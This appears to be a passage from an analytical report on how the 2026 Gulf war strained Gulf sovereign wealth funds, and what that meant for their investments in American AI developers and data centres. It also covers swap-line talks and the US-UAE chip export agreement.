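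The fund could avoid the discount by selling listed shares, but each sale would leave a larger share of its portfolio in assets that are hard to sell. A fund with $60 billion in private assets and $40 billion in listed ones is 60 percent illiquid. Selling $20 billion of shares raises that to 75 percent, and the fund still has to meet capital calls on its earlier commitments or face heavy penalties.

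Delaying investments saves only what the funds were about to spend. At the 2025 pace of $119 billion a year, even a complete halt would not have covered the almost $200 billion in war losses that the United Nations thought possible, according to Arab Center Washington DC. A government can start delaying immediately, but the savings build up over months, so it needs deposits or loans to pay its bills in the meantime.

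### Three earlier shocks

The most extreme case was Kuwait after Iraq invaded in August 1990. It lost its territory and its oil exports, and the government in exile lived on foreign investments of roughly $100 billion. Kuwait gave the United States about $16 billion towards the cost of the war. It did not export oil again until July 1991, because retreating Iraqi forces had set fire to hundreds of wells. By common estimates, Kuwait took more than $80 billion from its savings for the war and reconstruction. It also borrowed $5.5 billion from international banks in 1991, and it still kept its large stake in the German carmaker Daimler-Benz. A Gulf state will spend most of its savings if it has to, but no Gulf state in 2026 was in the position Kuwait was in in 1990.

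Oil prices fell more slowly between 2014 and 2016. Brent dropped from over $110 a barrel in June 2014 to below $30 in January 2016. The Saudi central bank's foreign reserves fell from about $737 billion in August 2014 to $536 billion at the end of 2016. In October 2016 the kingdom also sold $17.5 billion of bonds in its first international issue. PIF had bought a $3.5 billion stake in Uber that June. A government can therefore run down its reserves while its fund makes a large technology investment abroad.

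During the pandemic in 2020, Kuwait's government could not borrow because the law permitting it to do so had expired in 2017. It nearly emptied its General Reserve Fund, the savings it can use for the budget. It raised about $7 billion by selling some of that fund's assets to the Future Generations Fund, whose money it cannot spend freely. The state owns both funds, so it did not need an outside buyer. Kuwait has since passed a new debt law and could borrow in 2026.

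Saudi Arabia's central bank transferred $40 billion of its reserves to PIF in March and April 2020, and PIF bought shares in companies such as Boeing, Citigroup and Disney after their prices had collapsed. PIF's filings with the American securities regulator show US-listed holdings of nearly $10 billion at the end of March, up from about $2 billion three months earlier. It had sold many of the new stakes by the end of June. Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Saudi Arabia also sold a combined $24 billion of bonds in April 2020.

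The last two shocks are imperfect guides to 2026, because Gulf states earned less per barrel in those years but could still ship their oil.

### Borrowing during the war

In March 2026 the UAE sold bonds at yields up to 16 basis points (0.16 percentage points) above those of comparable US Treasuries. Arab Center Washington DC took this as a sign that Gulf governments had no urgent need for cash.

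The sale is weak evidence for that. It raised only 1.1 billion dirhams, about $300 million, according to Mid-East.Info's *UAE Treasury Bonds Auction Held in Line with March Schedule* (2026). The bids, worth 4.4 times that amount, came from primary dealers, the banks the government appoints to take part in its auctions. The bonds were in dirhams and were part of a programme the finance ministry had scheduled before the war. The auction showed that these banks still trusted the government and had dirhams to lend, but not what foreign investors would charge for several billion dollars.

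By late May the UAE had held three wartime debt sales in its local market, raising a total of 3.3 billion dirhams (about $900 million) at yields 6 to 23 basis points above Treasuries, Aletihad (2026) reported. That is less than 1% of what the UAE had promised to invest in the United States in an average year.

Abu Dhabi could evidently still borrow billions of dollars within weeks during the war, but no longer at the pre-war price. Before the war, the emirate sold $3 billion of five- and ten-year bonds at 20 and 25 basis points above Treasuries and received orders for more than four times as much, according to the Japanese bank MUFG. In April it raised about $4 billion by selling debt privately to a few investors. It paid extra to avoid a long public sale, according to To Vima's *U.A.E. Asks U.S. About a Wartime Financial Lifeline*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. The size of the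 premium is not public.

Weaker borrowers found it much harder to raise money. FAB Securities, the brokerage arm of an Abu Dhabi bank, counted only $1.1 billion of Gulf bond sales in March. The Dubai property developer Omniyat paid 7.25 percent, or 363 basis points above Treasuries, and a Qatari bank paid 6.25 percent. Many borrowers turned to syndicated loans, which a group of banks provides.

The rating agencies also distinguished between strong and weak states. S&P kept Abu Dhabi at AA, two steps below its top grade, in March, but it made that decision in the first week of the war, when it was assuming a short conflict. Fitch affirmed Qatar at AA in the spring. Moody's lowered its outlook for Bahrain to negative in late April, as Patterson notes, but Bahrain is not one of the large investors in American AI.

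### The talks on emergency dollars

While Abu Dhabi was borrowing privately, the UAE also sought help in Washington. In mid-April its central bank governor, Khaled Mohamed Balama, raised the idea of a currency swap line with US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve officials.

A swap line is a loan between central banks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Central Bank Currency Swaps Tracker* describes three steps, which would work like this for the UAE:

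1. The UAE's central bank hands over about 36.7 billion dirhams and receives $10 billion at the current exchange rate.
2. It lends the dollars to Emirati banks or companies that cannot get enough of them elsewhere.
3. On an agreed date, it returns the $10 billion with interest and takes back its dirhams at the original rate. At 4 percent a year, three months would cost $100 million.

A swap line has to be repaid, so it cannot replace lost oil income, but it can stop a temporary shortage of dollars from turning into a run on the currency or a forced sale of assets. Bessent told senators on 22 April that "many of our Gulf allies" had asked for swap lines, Treasury & Risk (2026) reported. He supported the idea, arguing that the lines would help prevent disorderly sales of American assets.

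Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador, denied that his country needed outside support, citing more than $2 trillion in sovereign investments, over $300 billion in central-bank reserves and about $1.5 trillion in bank deposits, according to The National (2026). The first two figures support his case, but the deposits are less reassuring because depositors who lose confidence can ask to exchange their dirhams for dollars. If a tenth of those deposits left the country, the central bank would need up to $150 billion, about half its reserves.

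The Emiratis also applied some pressure. According to American officials quoted in the report that To Vima carried, the Emiratis argued that Trump's attack had dragged them into the war and said a shortage of dollars might force them to sell oil in Chinese yuan.

The UAE had two possible lenders. One was the Federal Reserve, which can create dollars without a fixed limit. Foreign central banks were using almost $600 billion of its swap lines at the peak in December 2008, according to Axios' *How a swap line for Persian Gulf allies would break* (2026). But the Fed keeps permanent lines with only five central banks, and US officials thought its policy committee was unlikely to approve one for the UAE.

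The US Treasury can act alone through its Exchange Stabilization Fund, which it used for a $20 billion swap line to Argentina in 2025. The fund has about $218 billion on paper, but *What swap, Gulf?* (Lichfield and Rajaobelina-Phipps, 2026) found that it held only $23.5 billion in Treasuries and $19.3 billion in foreign currencies and securities. If Argentina and Mexico used their existing lines in full, about $14 billion would remain. Lending all of that to the UAE would increase its reserves by around 5 percent.

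The UAE also had a simpler way to get dollars, because a central bank that owns Treasuries can exchange them for cash at the Federal Reserve and buy them back later. Mark Sobel, a former US Treasury official, pointed this out in OMFIF's *US-UAE swap would be political, not financial* (2026) and concluded that the UAE wanted a signal of American support. The trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, came close to confirming this in May when he called a swap line "an elite matter", not a bailout, Maccioni reported. An analyst quoted in The National's *What are currency swap lines and how do they work* (2026) also saw a financial benefit, expecting an American line to make investors more confident about keeping money in dirhams.

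*Trump turned the dollar into a foreign policy tool* (Bove, 2026) reports that the two sides had not reached a deal by 16 June. There appears to have been no announcement since. The Council on Foreign Relations' tracker, updated in late October, still used Argentina as its example of a Treasury line.

The UAE was meanwhile offering credit to others. On 8 April it agreed a five-year swap line of 20 billion dirhams (about $5.4 billion) with Bahrain, according to the Central Bank of the UAE's *CBUAE and CBB Sign AED 20 billion AED/BHD Currency Swap Agreement* (2026). Zawya's *Bahrain has not used UAE swap, in talks over F1 race* reports that Bahrain had not drawn on the line when its minister discussed it with reporters. In September the UAE renewed a 5 billion dirham line with Egypt, according to Cabral's *UAE and Egypt renew Dh5bn currency swap deal to enhance economic development* (2026).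 The UAE can create the dirhams it lends, but the borrowers would probably want to change them into dollars, so a central bank that expected to run short of dollars would have had good reason to refuse.

In June, Bessent suggested another source of money. He said funds from Iranian accounts would pay for any damage Iran did to Gulf allies, according to Al-Monitor's *Bessent says Iran's frozen assets will pay for Gulf damage, Hormuz tolls* (2026). No finance ministry could safely include that money in its budget.

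### What analysts expected in spring 2026

Most analysts expected the funds to choose the low-cost options. The consultant Jahangir Aka, who predicted that they would slow their commitments and sell few assets, told Mills and colleagues in March that foreign investments were still producing income while the Gulf economies suffered. A government that sold them would lose one of its few sources of revenue that Iran could not attack. He expected governments to ask first whether the money would do more good at home.

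Diego López, the head of Global SWF, thought overseas investment would probably slow if the war dragged on. He told Semafor in April that the pandemic could serve as a guide. ADIA and the Kuwait Investment Authority might support government budgets and put less into private markets, while other funds might rescue airlines or finance local arms makers. He also thought some funds would look for bargains, as PIF had in 2020, and that Mubadala was well placed to do so. Karen Young, a Gulf specialist at Columbia University, expected the funds to "take longer to make allocation decisions" while defence, stimulus and reconstruction took priority.

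López's forecast matters most for American AI companies, because most of the direct Gulf stakes in them belong to MGX and other technology investors, not to the two funds he expected to help with budgets.

All three forecasts date from the first two months of the war. The long closure that followed made slower commitments more likely, since governments needed more money at home. It made widespread sales only slightly more likely, because Abu Dhabi and Qatar had strong credit and could keep borrowing. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, however, had larger deficits to finance and more reason to sell.

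## How Gulf money reaches American AI companies and data centres

Most analysts expected new Gulf commitments to slow. A slowdown would hurt some AI companies far more than others, because Gulf money enters the industry at several points and is a large share of the funding at only a few of them.

### The main channels

The table lists deals that Gulf investors had joined or agreed to before the war. The last column shows what the Gulf investor itself put in, where a figure exists.

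| Channel | Example | Headline value | Gulf investor's own money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in an AI developer | xAI's round of early 2026 | $20 billion | $3 billion from Humain, no figure for MGX |
| Shares in an AI developer | Anthropic's round of February 2026 | $30 billion | MGX was discussing "hundreds of millions" |
| Shares in an AI developer | Anthropic's round of September 2025 | $13 billion | No figure for QIA |
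| Data-centre venture | Stargate | $500 billion | No confirmed figure for MGX |
| Purchase of a data-centre company | Aligned Data Centers | $40 billion | No figure for MGX |
| Start-up | Crusoe | $1.4 billion | No figure for Mubadala |
| Fund manager | Blackstone infrastructure fund | $20 billion | $20 billion from PIF |

A fund that buys new shares in an AI developer gives the company cash to spend on staff, chips and rented computing. MGX was a "significant investor" in OpenAI's $6.6 billion round in 2024, according to Akin's *Ruler of Abu Dhabi Chairs MGX's 2024 Year-End Board Meeting*, and it invested again in later rounds. QIA invested in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in September 2025. Five months later, shortly before the war, MGX co-led Anthropic's next round. Mubadala had already listed Anthropic among MGX's investments in its results for 2024, although EnterpriseAM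 described QIA as the company's only known Middle Eastern backer before that round.

Saudi, Qatari, Omani and Emirati investors all backed xAI. Humain's $3 billion was the largest Gulf contribution with a published figure. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) reported that xAI then merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and that Humain's stake became SpaceX shares.

Much of the money that AI developers raise ends up paying for data centres. Anthropic reports modest capital spending of its own because it rents computing from Amazon and Google, according to IFSWF's *Concentration and Convergence* (2026), the annual review of an international association of sovereign wealth funds. If a Gulf fund stopped buying Anthropic shares, Amazon and Google could therefore earn less from renting out computing.

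Stargate and Aligned involve Gulf investors more directly in data centres. Stargate is planned to cost $500 billion in total, most of which has to come from other partners and lenders. In October 2025, MGX and the BlackRock-led AI Infrastructure Partnership agreed to buy Aligned, an existing business. The purchase price went to Aligned's previous owners, so the deal did not itself pay for a new data centre. The buyers have since committed a further $5 billion to expanding Aligned, which is more useful to the AI buildout.

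Crusoe, an American company that builds AI data centres, raised $1.4 billion in 2025 from investors including Mubadala. Companies like it have no large cloud business to pay for construction, so they rely on outside investors and lenders.

Commitments to fund managers are the hardest to trace to AI, because the manager chooses what to buy. PIF announced its $20 billion commitment to a Blackstone infrastructure fund in 2017, although Patterson gives it as an example of investments made in 2025. The commitment exceeds the roughly $7 billion that PIF invested in 2025 apart from Electronic Arts. An infrastructure fund may also own toll roads and ports, so only part of the $20 billion could have reached data centres.

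### Separating Gulf money from the headline value

A Gulf investor can have a prominent role in a deal while supplying little of the money. On 10 February, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic's $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was in talks to contribute hundreds of millions of dollars. The round raised $30 billion. If MGX paid less than $1 billion, it supplied at most about 3 percent, though it may have raised its offer before it became a co-leader. By comparison, Humain's $3 billion was 15 percent of xAI's round.

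The gap can be wider in infrastructure deals because buyers borrow much of the price. If the AI Infrastructure Partnership borrowed 70 percent of the price, as in its overall plan, a $40 billion purchase would need $12 billion from investors. If Gulf investors supplied a third of that, they would contribute $4 billion, a tenth of the headline value. The actual split could be quite different.

Totals for individual funds can have the same problem. EnterpriseAM reported that Mubadala spent $4.9 billion on AI in 2025, more than any other state investor. The report listed the whole $1.4 billion Crusoe round as part of that sum. If the total includes whole rounds, Mubadala itself spent less than $4.9 billion.

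MGX also invests on behalf of others. By July 2026 it had raised $49 billion for its first fund, according to Quartz (2026). Any of that money that came from investors outside the Gulf does not depend on Abu Dhabi's budget.

### How much the AI buildout depends on the Gulf

The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, pay for most of the AI buildout. David Pan of the rating agency Moody's estimated that they were committing roughly $650 billion to American AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom*. IFSWF put their planned capital spending, in and outside the United States, at about $750 billion. The research group Epoch AI wrote in *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) that the money comes mostly from the companies' profits and from bond markets, and put Gulf investment in AI at tens of billions of dollars a year.

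Plans and spending from before the war suggest a sum near the bottom of that range. MGX expected to spend about $10 billion a year, according to The Circuit's *Abu Dhabi's MGX envisions $10 billion in annual spending on AI* (2026). Mubadala, ADIA and ADQ together spent $7.1 billion on AI in 2025. Combined, that is about $17 billion, or less than 3 percent of the $650 billion. The $17 billion leaves out Saudi, Qatari and Kuwaiti money, but it includes investments outside the United States and may count some of Mubadala's money twice, since Mubadala is a founding partner of MGX. Even $40 billion a year would be about 6 percent of the $650 billion.

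Gulf money makes up a larger share of the funding for AI companies that are not hyperscalers. American AI firms attracted $194 billion of venture capital in 2025, according to the OECD (2026). The same $17 billion would be about 9 percent of that, although the true share is probably lower because some Gulf money went into data centres rather than venture rounds. The OECD also found that deals above $1 billion made up roughly half of all AI venture investment. Few investors can fund deals of that size, so losing one of them matters more than losing the same amount of money from smaller investors.

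Developers have behaved as if Gulf money mattered. CNBC reported that OpenAI was seeking $50 billion from the region's big funds in early 2026, equal to 41 percent of the $122 billion it later raised in a funding round. In a leaked 2025 memo quoted by Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated the capital available in the Middle East at "easily $100B or more". He decided to seek some of it despite moral reservations about enriching "dictators".

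MGX nevertheless acquired a small stake in Anthropic. When the company went public in November 2026, an MGX spokesperson put the fund's paper gain at about $20 billion. 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026) reported that this would make MGX one of Anthropic's largest institutional investors, excluding founders and strategic shareholders. But Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at that day's closing price, so MGX owned less than 2 percent unless it had paid more than $15 billion for its shares. Amazon owned 14.6 percent and Google 13.4 percent, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

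### Why the estimates of the Gulf share differ so much

Published figures for sovereign investment in AI range from about $20 billion over six years to $2 trillion. They differ mainly in whose money is counted, what qualifies as AI, and whether the money was spent or only promised.

| Source | Whose money | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global SWF | State investors worldwide | AI alone, 2020–2025 | $21.2 billion, of which Gulf funds $13.4 billion |
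| Global SWF | State investors worldwide | Wider digital sector, including data centres | $107.6 billion, of which Gulf funds $41.9 billion |
| Global SWF | State investors worldwide | "AI and digitalisation", 2025 | $66 billion |
| IFSWF | Sovereign funds worldwide | Disclosed stakes in technology and data centres, 2025 | about $18 billion |
| IE University | Sovereign funds worldwide | AI-related direct deals, 18 months to December 2025 | about $135 billion |
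| Jack Selby | Middle Eastern investors | Commitments to AI over five years | "roughly a quarter" of the world total |
| Figure cited by Parmy Olson | Middle Eastern states | Long-term pledges | $2 trillion |

Global SWF's $66 billion figure covers state investors worldwide, including pension funds, and is not limited to AI. Technology made up only 12 percent of state investors' deals in 2025, or about $33 billion, so the $66 billion must include assets that Global SWF also counts under other headings, such as infrastructure. The blogger highabsolutevalue treated the figure as Gulf money in *The Hormuz Chokehold affects AI funding too*, using it to show how much AI funding the closure of the strait threatened.

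The narrower Gulf figures come from The Times Kuwait's *Kuwait invests $9bn in AI and digital sectors*, which drew on the same Global SWF report. They cast doubt on part of the $66 billion. The Star reported that Kuwait's fund invested $6 billion in AI and digitalisation in 2025, but The Times Kuwait gave the same amount as the fund's digital investment over five years. The five-year period seems more likely, because the fund invested only $6.5 billion across all sectors in 2025.

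IE University, in Spain, arrived at a much larger sum. It counted $404 billion of direct deals by sovereign funds, about a third of them related to AI, according to DealStreetAsia's *Geopolitical shifts drive sovereign funds towards national priorities, study finds*. The university's examples include Stargate. If it counted the full value of deals that sovereign funds shared with other investors, that would explain much of the gap, although a broader definition of AI could also contribute. IFSWF's total is low partly because it includes only disclosed direct investments, which leaves out AI shares the funds own through stock-market portfolios.

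Selby, who manages the family office of the technology investor Peter Thiel, gave CNBC his estimate of a quarter in the spring but did not explain how he had calculated it. According to the same article, hyperscalers were expected to spend $700 billion a year. A quarter of that would be $175 billion, well above the $119 billion that seven large Gulf funds invested in total in 2025. Selby's estimate is therefore plausible only if it includes promises that the funds had no clear means of paying for, or if other investors are paying for some of the projects. He also thought half of the money was for data centres in the Middle East, which would leave an eighth for projects elsewhere.

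The $2 trillion figure has an even weaker connection to AI. Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, attributed it to "some estimates" of pledges to the AI boom. It may be the White House's total for Trump's 2025 Gulf tour or the sum of the original Saudi and Emirati pledges, but both cover all sectors.

The summary at the top of Reuters' *US AI Boom Drew Half of All Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments* (2026), as republished by an American website, contains a similar mistake. It describes $132 billion of investment as AI deals. According to the article, that figure is total state investment in the United States, and a third of it came from investors other than sovereign wealth funds.

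Global SWF's figures are the best guide to what Gulf funds had spent, though they probably miss some of MGX's deals. The larger figures better reflect what companies hoped to receive.

### What forecasters expected in the spring

Patterson, among the more worried, argued that hyperscalers might have to borrow more if Gulf money became scarce, and that shareholders were already nervous about the companies' debts. She noted that Meta's share price fell more than 20 percent in a week after it announced a $30 billion bond issue in October 2025. Large technology companies make up so much of the American stock market that a similar reaction across the sector could pull down share prices generally and weaken consumer confidence. She saw no equally large investor ready to replace the Gulf, since the funds of Japan, Norway and Singapore were smaller in total or followed different strategies.

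Her argument is less convincing for hyperscalers such as Microsoft and Google than for AI developers and data-centre owners, the main recipients of money in the deals described above. If hyperscalers had to borrow to replace the whole $17 billion a year, the extra debt would be little more than half of Meta's single bond issue. Share prices could still fall if investors took a Gulf retreat as a sign that AI was overvalued, but the loss of confidence would then do more damage than the missing money.

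Olson also thought hyperscalers were more exposed than AI developers, but mainly because of energy. She pointed out in The Star's *How the Iran war could split the AI boom in two* that natural gas supplied about 40 percent of the power for American data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic had growing revenue from customers who were unlikely to cancel, and could postpone training new models if power became too expensive.

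Epoch AI's analysis, published on 10 April, undermines the first half of that argument. American gas prices had stayed stable because the country's export terminals were already running at full capacity, so buyers in Europe and Asia could not bid for more American gas. The second half does not account for what the developers themselves have to pay. Anthropic, for example, had $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the 12 months after September 2026, nearly four times the annual revenue that Olson cited in March. Its revenue has grown since, but a company with such commitments is not well protected from a shortage of capital.

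Epoch AI rated the risk to Gulf funding as high and its importance to AI as medium to high. Unless the war escalated dramatically, however, it expected no major effect on the industry, even if the strait stayed closed for many more months. Hyperscalers could pay for most of the construction themselves, and chipmakers were profitable enough to outbid other buyers for scarce supplies. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, spent about $3 billion on electricity in 2024, less than 3 percent of its revenue. The same reasoning applied to helium, which chip factories need. The Gulf supplies about a third of it. Epoch AI was more concerned about planned data centres in Europe and Asia, where a 10 to 20 percent rise in total costs could stop some projects.

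Epoch AI also noted that Gulf investors confident about AI could sell other assets to keep buying, though it considered this risky.

Selby, the most pessimistic, warned that a Gulf retreat could take hundreds of billions of dollars out of AI, which follows from his very high estimate of the Gulf share. He was raising money for a venture fund that invests away from the main American technology centres, so he had a commercial interest in persuading investors that the most popular AI companies were overpriced.

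Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry* warned that expensive energy could push up inflation and interest rates when investors were already withdrawing from private credit funds, which lend to many AI projects. Higher rates would affect every borrower, including those with no Gulf investors. The OECD had warned in February, before the war, that venture capital markets are cyclical, and a general downturn could remove several sources of money at once.

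Epoch AI's forecast has held up best. The long closure it assumed did happen, yet by mid-year hyperscalers still planned to spend about $750 billion and AI developers continued to raise record sums. MGX was still investing in those developers, however, so this does not prove that they could have done without Gulf money.

### Stock market listings as a substitute

A company that sells shares to the public can raise money from millions of investors, so it depends less on a few large funds. Two big AI developers went public in 2026. xAI listed in June as part of SpaceX, and Anthropic followed in November with a sale that initially raised $81.3 billion, breaking SpaceX's record for the largest stock market debut, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026).

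Anthropic's total was even larger. Anthropic (2026) announced that its public sale reached $93.5 billion after its banks bought extra shares for resale, and that seven companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The private buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC, none of them from the Gulf. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after expenses and payments to existing shareholders who sold stock.

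Zinner explains that $12.5 billion of this was not additional money, because it came from purchases by Google and AMD that counted towards financing they had already promised Anthropic. The other $104.5 billion or so is still more than ten times what MGX had planned to spend on AI in a year, and more than the $100 billion that Amodei had hoped the Middle East could provide.

The listing has therefore largely removed Anthropic's immediate need for sovereign money. The proceeds would cover its commitments for the year to September 2027 even if it had no revenue, but only about 13 percent of its total commitments of roughly $900 billion, which extend over many years. Anthropic will have to pay for most of the rest from revenue, borrowing or further share sales.

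Part of the substitute for Gulf money is more exposed to a fall in demand for AI. Five of the seven private buyers already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners. If demand fell, these suppliers would lose sales just as Anthropic needed more cash from them. A Gulf fund with income from oil and gas would not lose income in the same way, although a war in the Gulf could reduce its income while demand for AI was strong.

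Gulf investors can also buy shares when AI companies go public. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reported that MGX bought more Anthropic shares in the public offering. But Anthropic no longer needed any particular fund to take part. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer, according to a Bloomberg report in the same newspaper. True demand was probably lower, because investors often ask for more shares than they want when they expect to receive only some of them, but Anthropic could still have found other buyers for MGX's shares.

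OpenAI does not yet have this alternative. It was still private in early December 2026, and its latest private valuation target was $1.25 trillion, down from an earlier one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Until it lists, it has to raise very large sums from a few investors. Private data-centre builders such as Crusoe are in a similar position on a smaller scale. OpenAI and these builders have more to lose from a slowdown in Gulf investment than Anthropic does after its listing, or than the hyperscalers ever did.

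## Whether Gulf investment gives leverage over Washington

Some American AI companies would miss Gulf money, so Gulf governments could try to use it to influence President Trump. Some commentators thought the March reports were meant to do this by warning him that the money might stop unless he ended the war.

### The case for a deliberate warning

The Financial Times published its report on the sixth day of the war, when a warning might still have shortened the fighting. A Gulf official who only wanted to check budgets had no need to tell a foreign newspaper, and an adviser to a Gulf government told the paper that the White House had noticed. According to Siasat's *Gulf states weigh pulling investments from US, as war impacts budget*, the Financial Times suggested that a lasting shift of investment away from the West could push Trump towards diplomacy. That suggestion appears to be the newspaper's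 own, and neither of the anonymous officials made investment conditional on peace in the published accounts.

Anger at the war provided a motive. On the day the report appeared, the Emirati billionaire Khalaf Al Habtoor demanded to know, in an open letter to Trump, what right he had to pull the Gulf into the conflict. Al Habtoor also asked whether the billions that Gulf states had given to Trump's Board of Peace were paying for peace or for the war, IBTimes UK reported. Al Habtoor does not speak for a government, but sources close to Gulf governments told Reuters that many people there blamed Trump for bringing them into a war shaped largely by Israel.

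The Reuters commentary in The Daily Star makes the fullest case that the Gulf states could use their money to send Washington a message. They had already spent heavily to win Trump's goodwill. Qatar gave him a Boeing 747, and entities linked to a senior Abu Dhabi royal bought a stake in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. Trump later attacked Iran against the advice of some Gulf states.

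The commentary is less convincing about what the Gulf states could have threatened. It says that withdrawing from the Paramount or Electronic Arts takeovers would be extremely difficult legally, and that selling MGX's stakes in OpenAI and Stargate might hurt the UAE more than the United States. That leaves the loosely defined pledges and smaller targets, such as a $4 billion Saudi sports investment. The sports deal is about 0.4 percent of the almost $1 trillion Saudi Arabia had promised, and Trump probably would not have changed his war policy to save it.

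### What Gulf governments wanted in March

A threat meant to end the war makes sense only if the governments making it wanted the war to end soon. In late March, Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations argued in *Gulf Leaders Didn't Want the Iran War* that they did not want it to end soon. He wrote that they were privately frustrated with the United States and Israel but had not pressed Trump to stop, and had advised him against stopping too early. They feared that Iran would survive the war with control of the Strait of Hormuz and the ability to attack them again.

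Al Otaiba took the same position publicly in his Wall Street Journal article, so the UAE is an unlikely source of a threat meant to force a ceasefire. Arab Center Washington DC mentions reports that the Saudi and Emirati leaders had encouraged Trump to intensify the attacks, but is sceptical of them.

A Qatari official is more likely to have hoped to alarm Washington. Qatar's foreign ministry supported diplomacy, and its spokesman had talked openly about pulling investments. An official from one government could have had this aim even if the other two governments were only checking their budgets.

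By September the Gulf states were asking Trump to avoid further escalation, so a threat would have suited their aims better than in March. The UAE instead offered reassurance. In October, Al Otaiba said the $1.4 trillion plan was ahead of its first-year targets, according to EconoTimes' *UAE Says $1.4 Trillion U.S. Investment Plan Is Ahead* (2026). He did not disclose the targets or an itemised total.

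### Why selling American assets would be a weak threat

A fund that sold its American shares in protest would bear much of the cost itself, because a hurried sale would lower the price it received and take no cash from the companies. Arab Center Washington DC concluded that withdrawing investments would hurt the Gulf funds more than the American economy, and that the Gulf's supposed leverage was "likely illusory".

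Selling US government debt would not work much better. The Gulf states hold about 2 to 3 percent of Treasury securities, compared with Japan's 13 percent, according to the same analysis. These appear to be shares of foreign-held Treasuries, so the Gulf's share of the whole market is even smaller. A sudden sale could unsettle traders for a few days, but the Gulf states hold too little to raise American borrowing costs for long.

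The sellers would also struggle to find similar investments elsewhere. The strongest AI developers are American, and the main alternatives are Chinese. Washington restricted chip exports to the Gulf in 2023 because it feared the technology would reach China, and large Emirati investments in Chinese AI would revive that fear.

Withholding new money is a more credible threat, because it costs a fund only the returns it might have earned. A company such as OpenAI would notice if the funds stopped investing, since Patterson saw no equally large replacement. But this would put only indirect pressure on Trump, who would have to care enough about the company's funding to change his policy on Iran.

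### The 2025 US-UAE AI agreement

The UAE also needs advanced chips from the United States for its plan to become a centre for AI, and it cannot easily buy them elsewhere. Nvidia designs most of them, and the US Commerce Department controls their export.

The United States and the UAE announced an AI agreement during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. It provides for a 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi as part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*. The United States also agreed to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest there. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is building the first gigawatt for OpenAI with Oracle, Nvidia and other partners, according to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*.

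In return, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals*. It also agreed to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to stop American technology from being diverted.

The matching clause is loose because the White House did not say whether a whole site would count or only the investor's share. An investor that supplied a tenth of the money for a 1-gigawatt site in Texas could say it had helped to finance a gigawatt.

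Officials seem to have applied a stricter test, based on money. Under the agreement, the UAE was to invest one dollar in the United States for every dollar's worth of chips shipped to the UAE, according to the Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025). This apparently applied even to chips owned by American companies operating in the UAE.

The order of investment and chip approvals also favoured Washington. In the autumn of 2025, the Commerce Department approved several billion dollars' worth of chips for Oracle and other American companies in the UAE, but only after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a similar amount, a US official told Bloomberg. The timing of later licences would depend partly on how Emirati investment progressed. G42 received nothing in that round, and the slow pace frustrated some Emirati officials. Holding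 back investment to punish Trump would therefore have risked the UAE's own supply of chips.

China could not have replaced the UAE's supply of American chips. The United States planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year for the UAE, a fifth of them for G42. The Chinese company Huawei was offering potential Emirati customers a few thousand older-generation chips, plus remote access to better systems in China.

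Washington had its own reasons to approve the exports, however. They brought American companies revenue, and Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, argued that they kept China out of the Middle East. Emirati investment therefore does not fully explain the licences.

### Approvals and deliveries during the war

In November 2025 the United States approved the first chip exports to Gulf-owned companies under Trump's new agreements. G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips if they met security and reporting conditions, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Humain received its first shipment that December, as Arabian Business reported in *Saudi PIF-backed HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips*.

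The war did not stop this cooperation. On 26 March 2026, while Iran was firing at the UAE, American and Emirati officials held the first meeting of the working group set up to carry out the 2025 agreement, according to The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026). On 8 May, the Emirati ambassador, Al Otaiba, announced that the first batch of advanced chips had arrived. "We are not hedging, we are not diversifying", he said of his country's reliance on American technology, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). His statement suggests that he was not trying to make Washington fear the loss of Emirati money.

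On 10 July, three days after large American strikes on Iran, the Commerce Department relaxed its export controls on the UAE, as Freifeld reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026). Emirati government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, could now receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a licence.

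In its rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), the department praised the UAE's "key role advancing U.S. interests" in the war and described the country as a major source of direct investment, "valued at over $1 trillion". The White House had put Emirati direct investment at only $35 billion in 2023, so the larger figure probably includes shares and bonds, or money the UAE had promised but not yet invested. The department also said it intended to look favourably on chip export applications involving MGX.

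The rule may have loosened the link between chips and investment. The department said it would judge further applicants on national security, foreign policy and their record of following export rules, and it mentioned no investment quota. But it kept leverage over the UAE's own AI industry, because G42 and Core42 will lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or win approval again.

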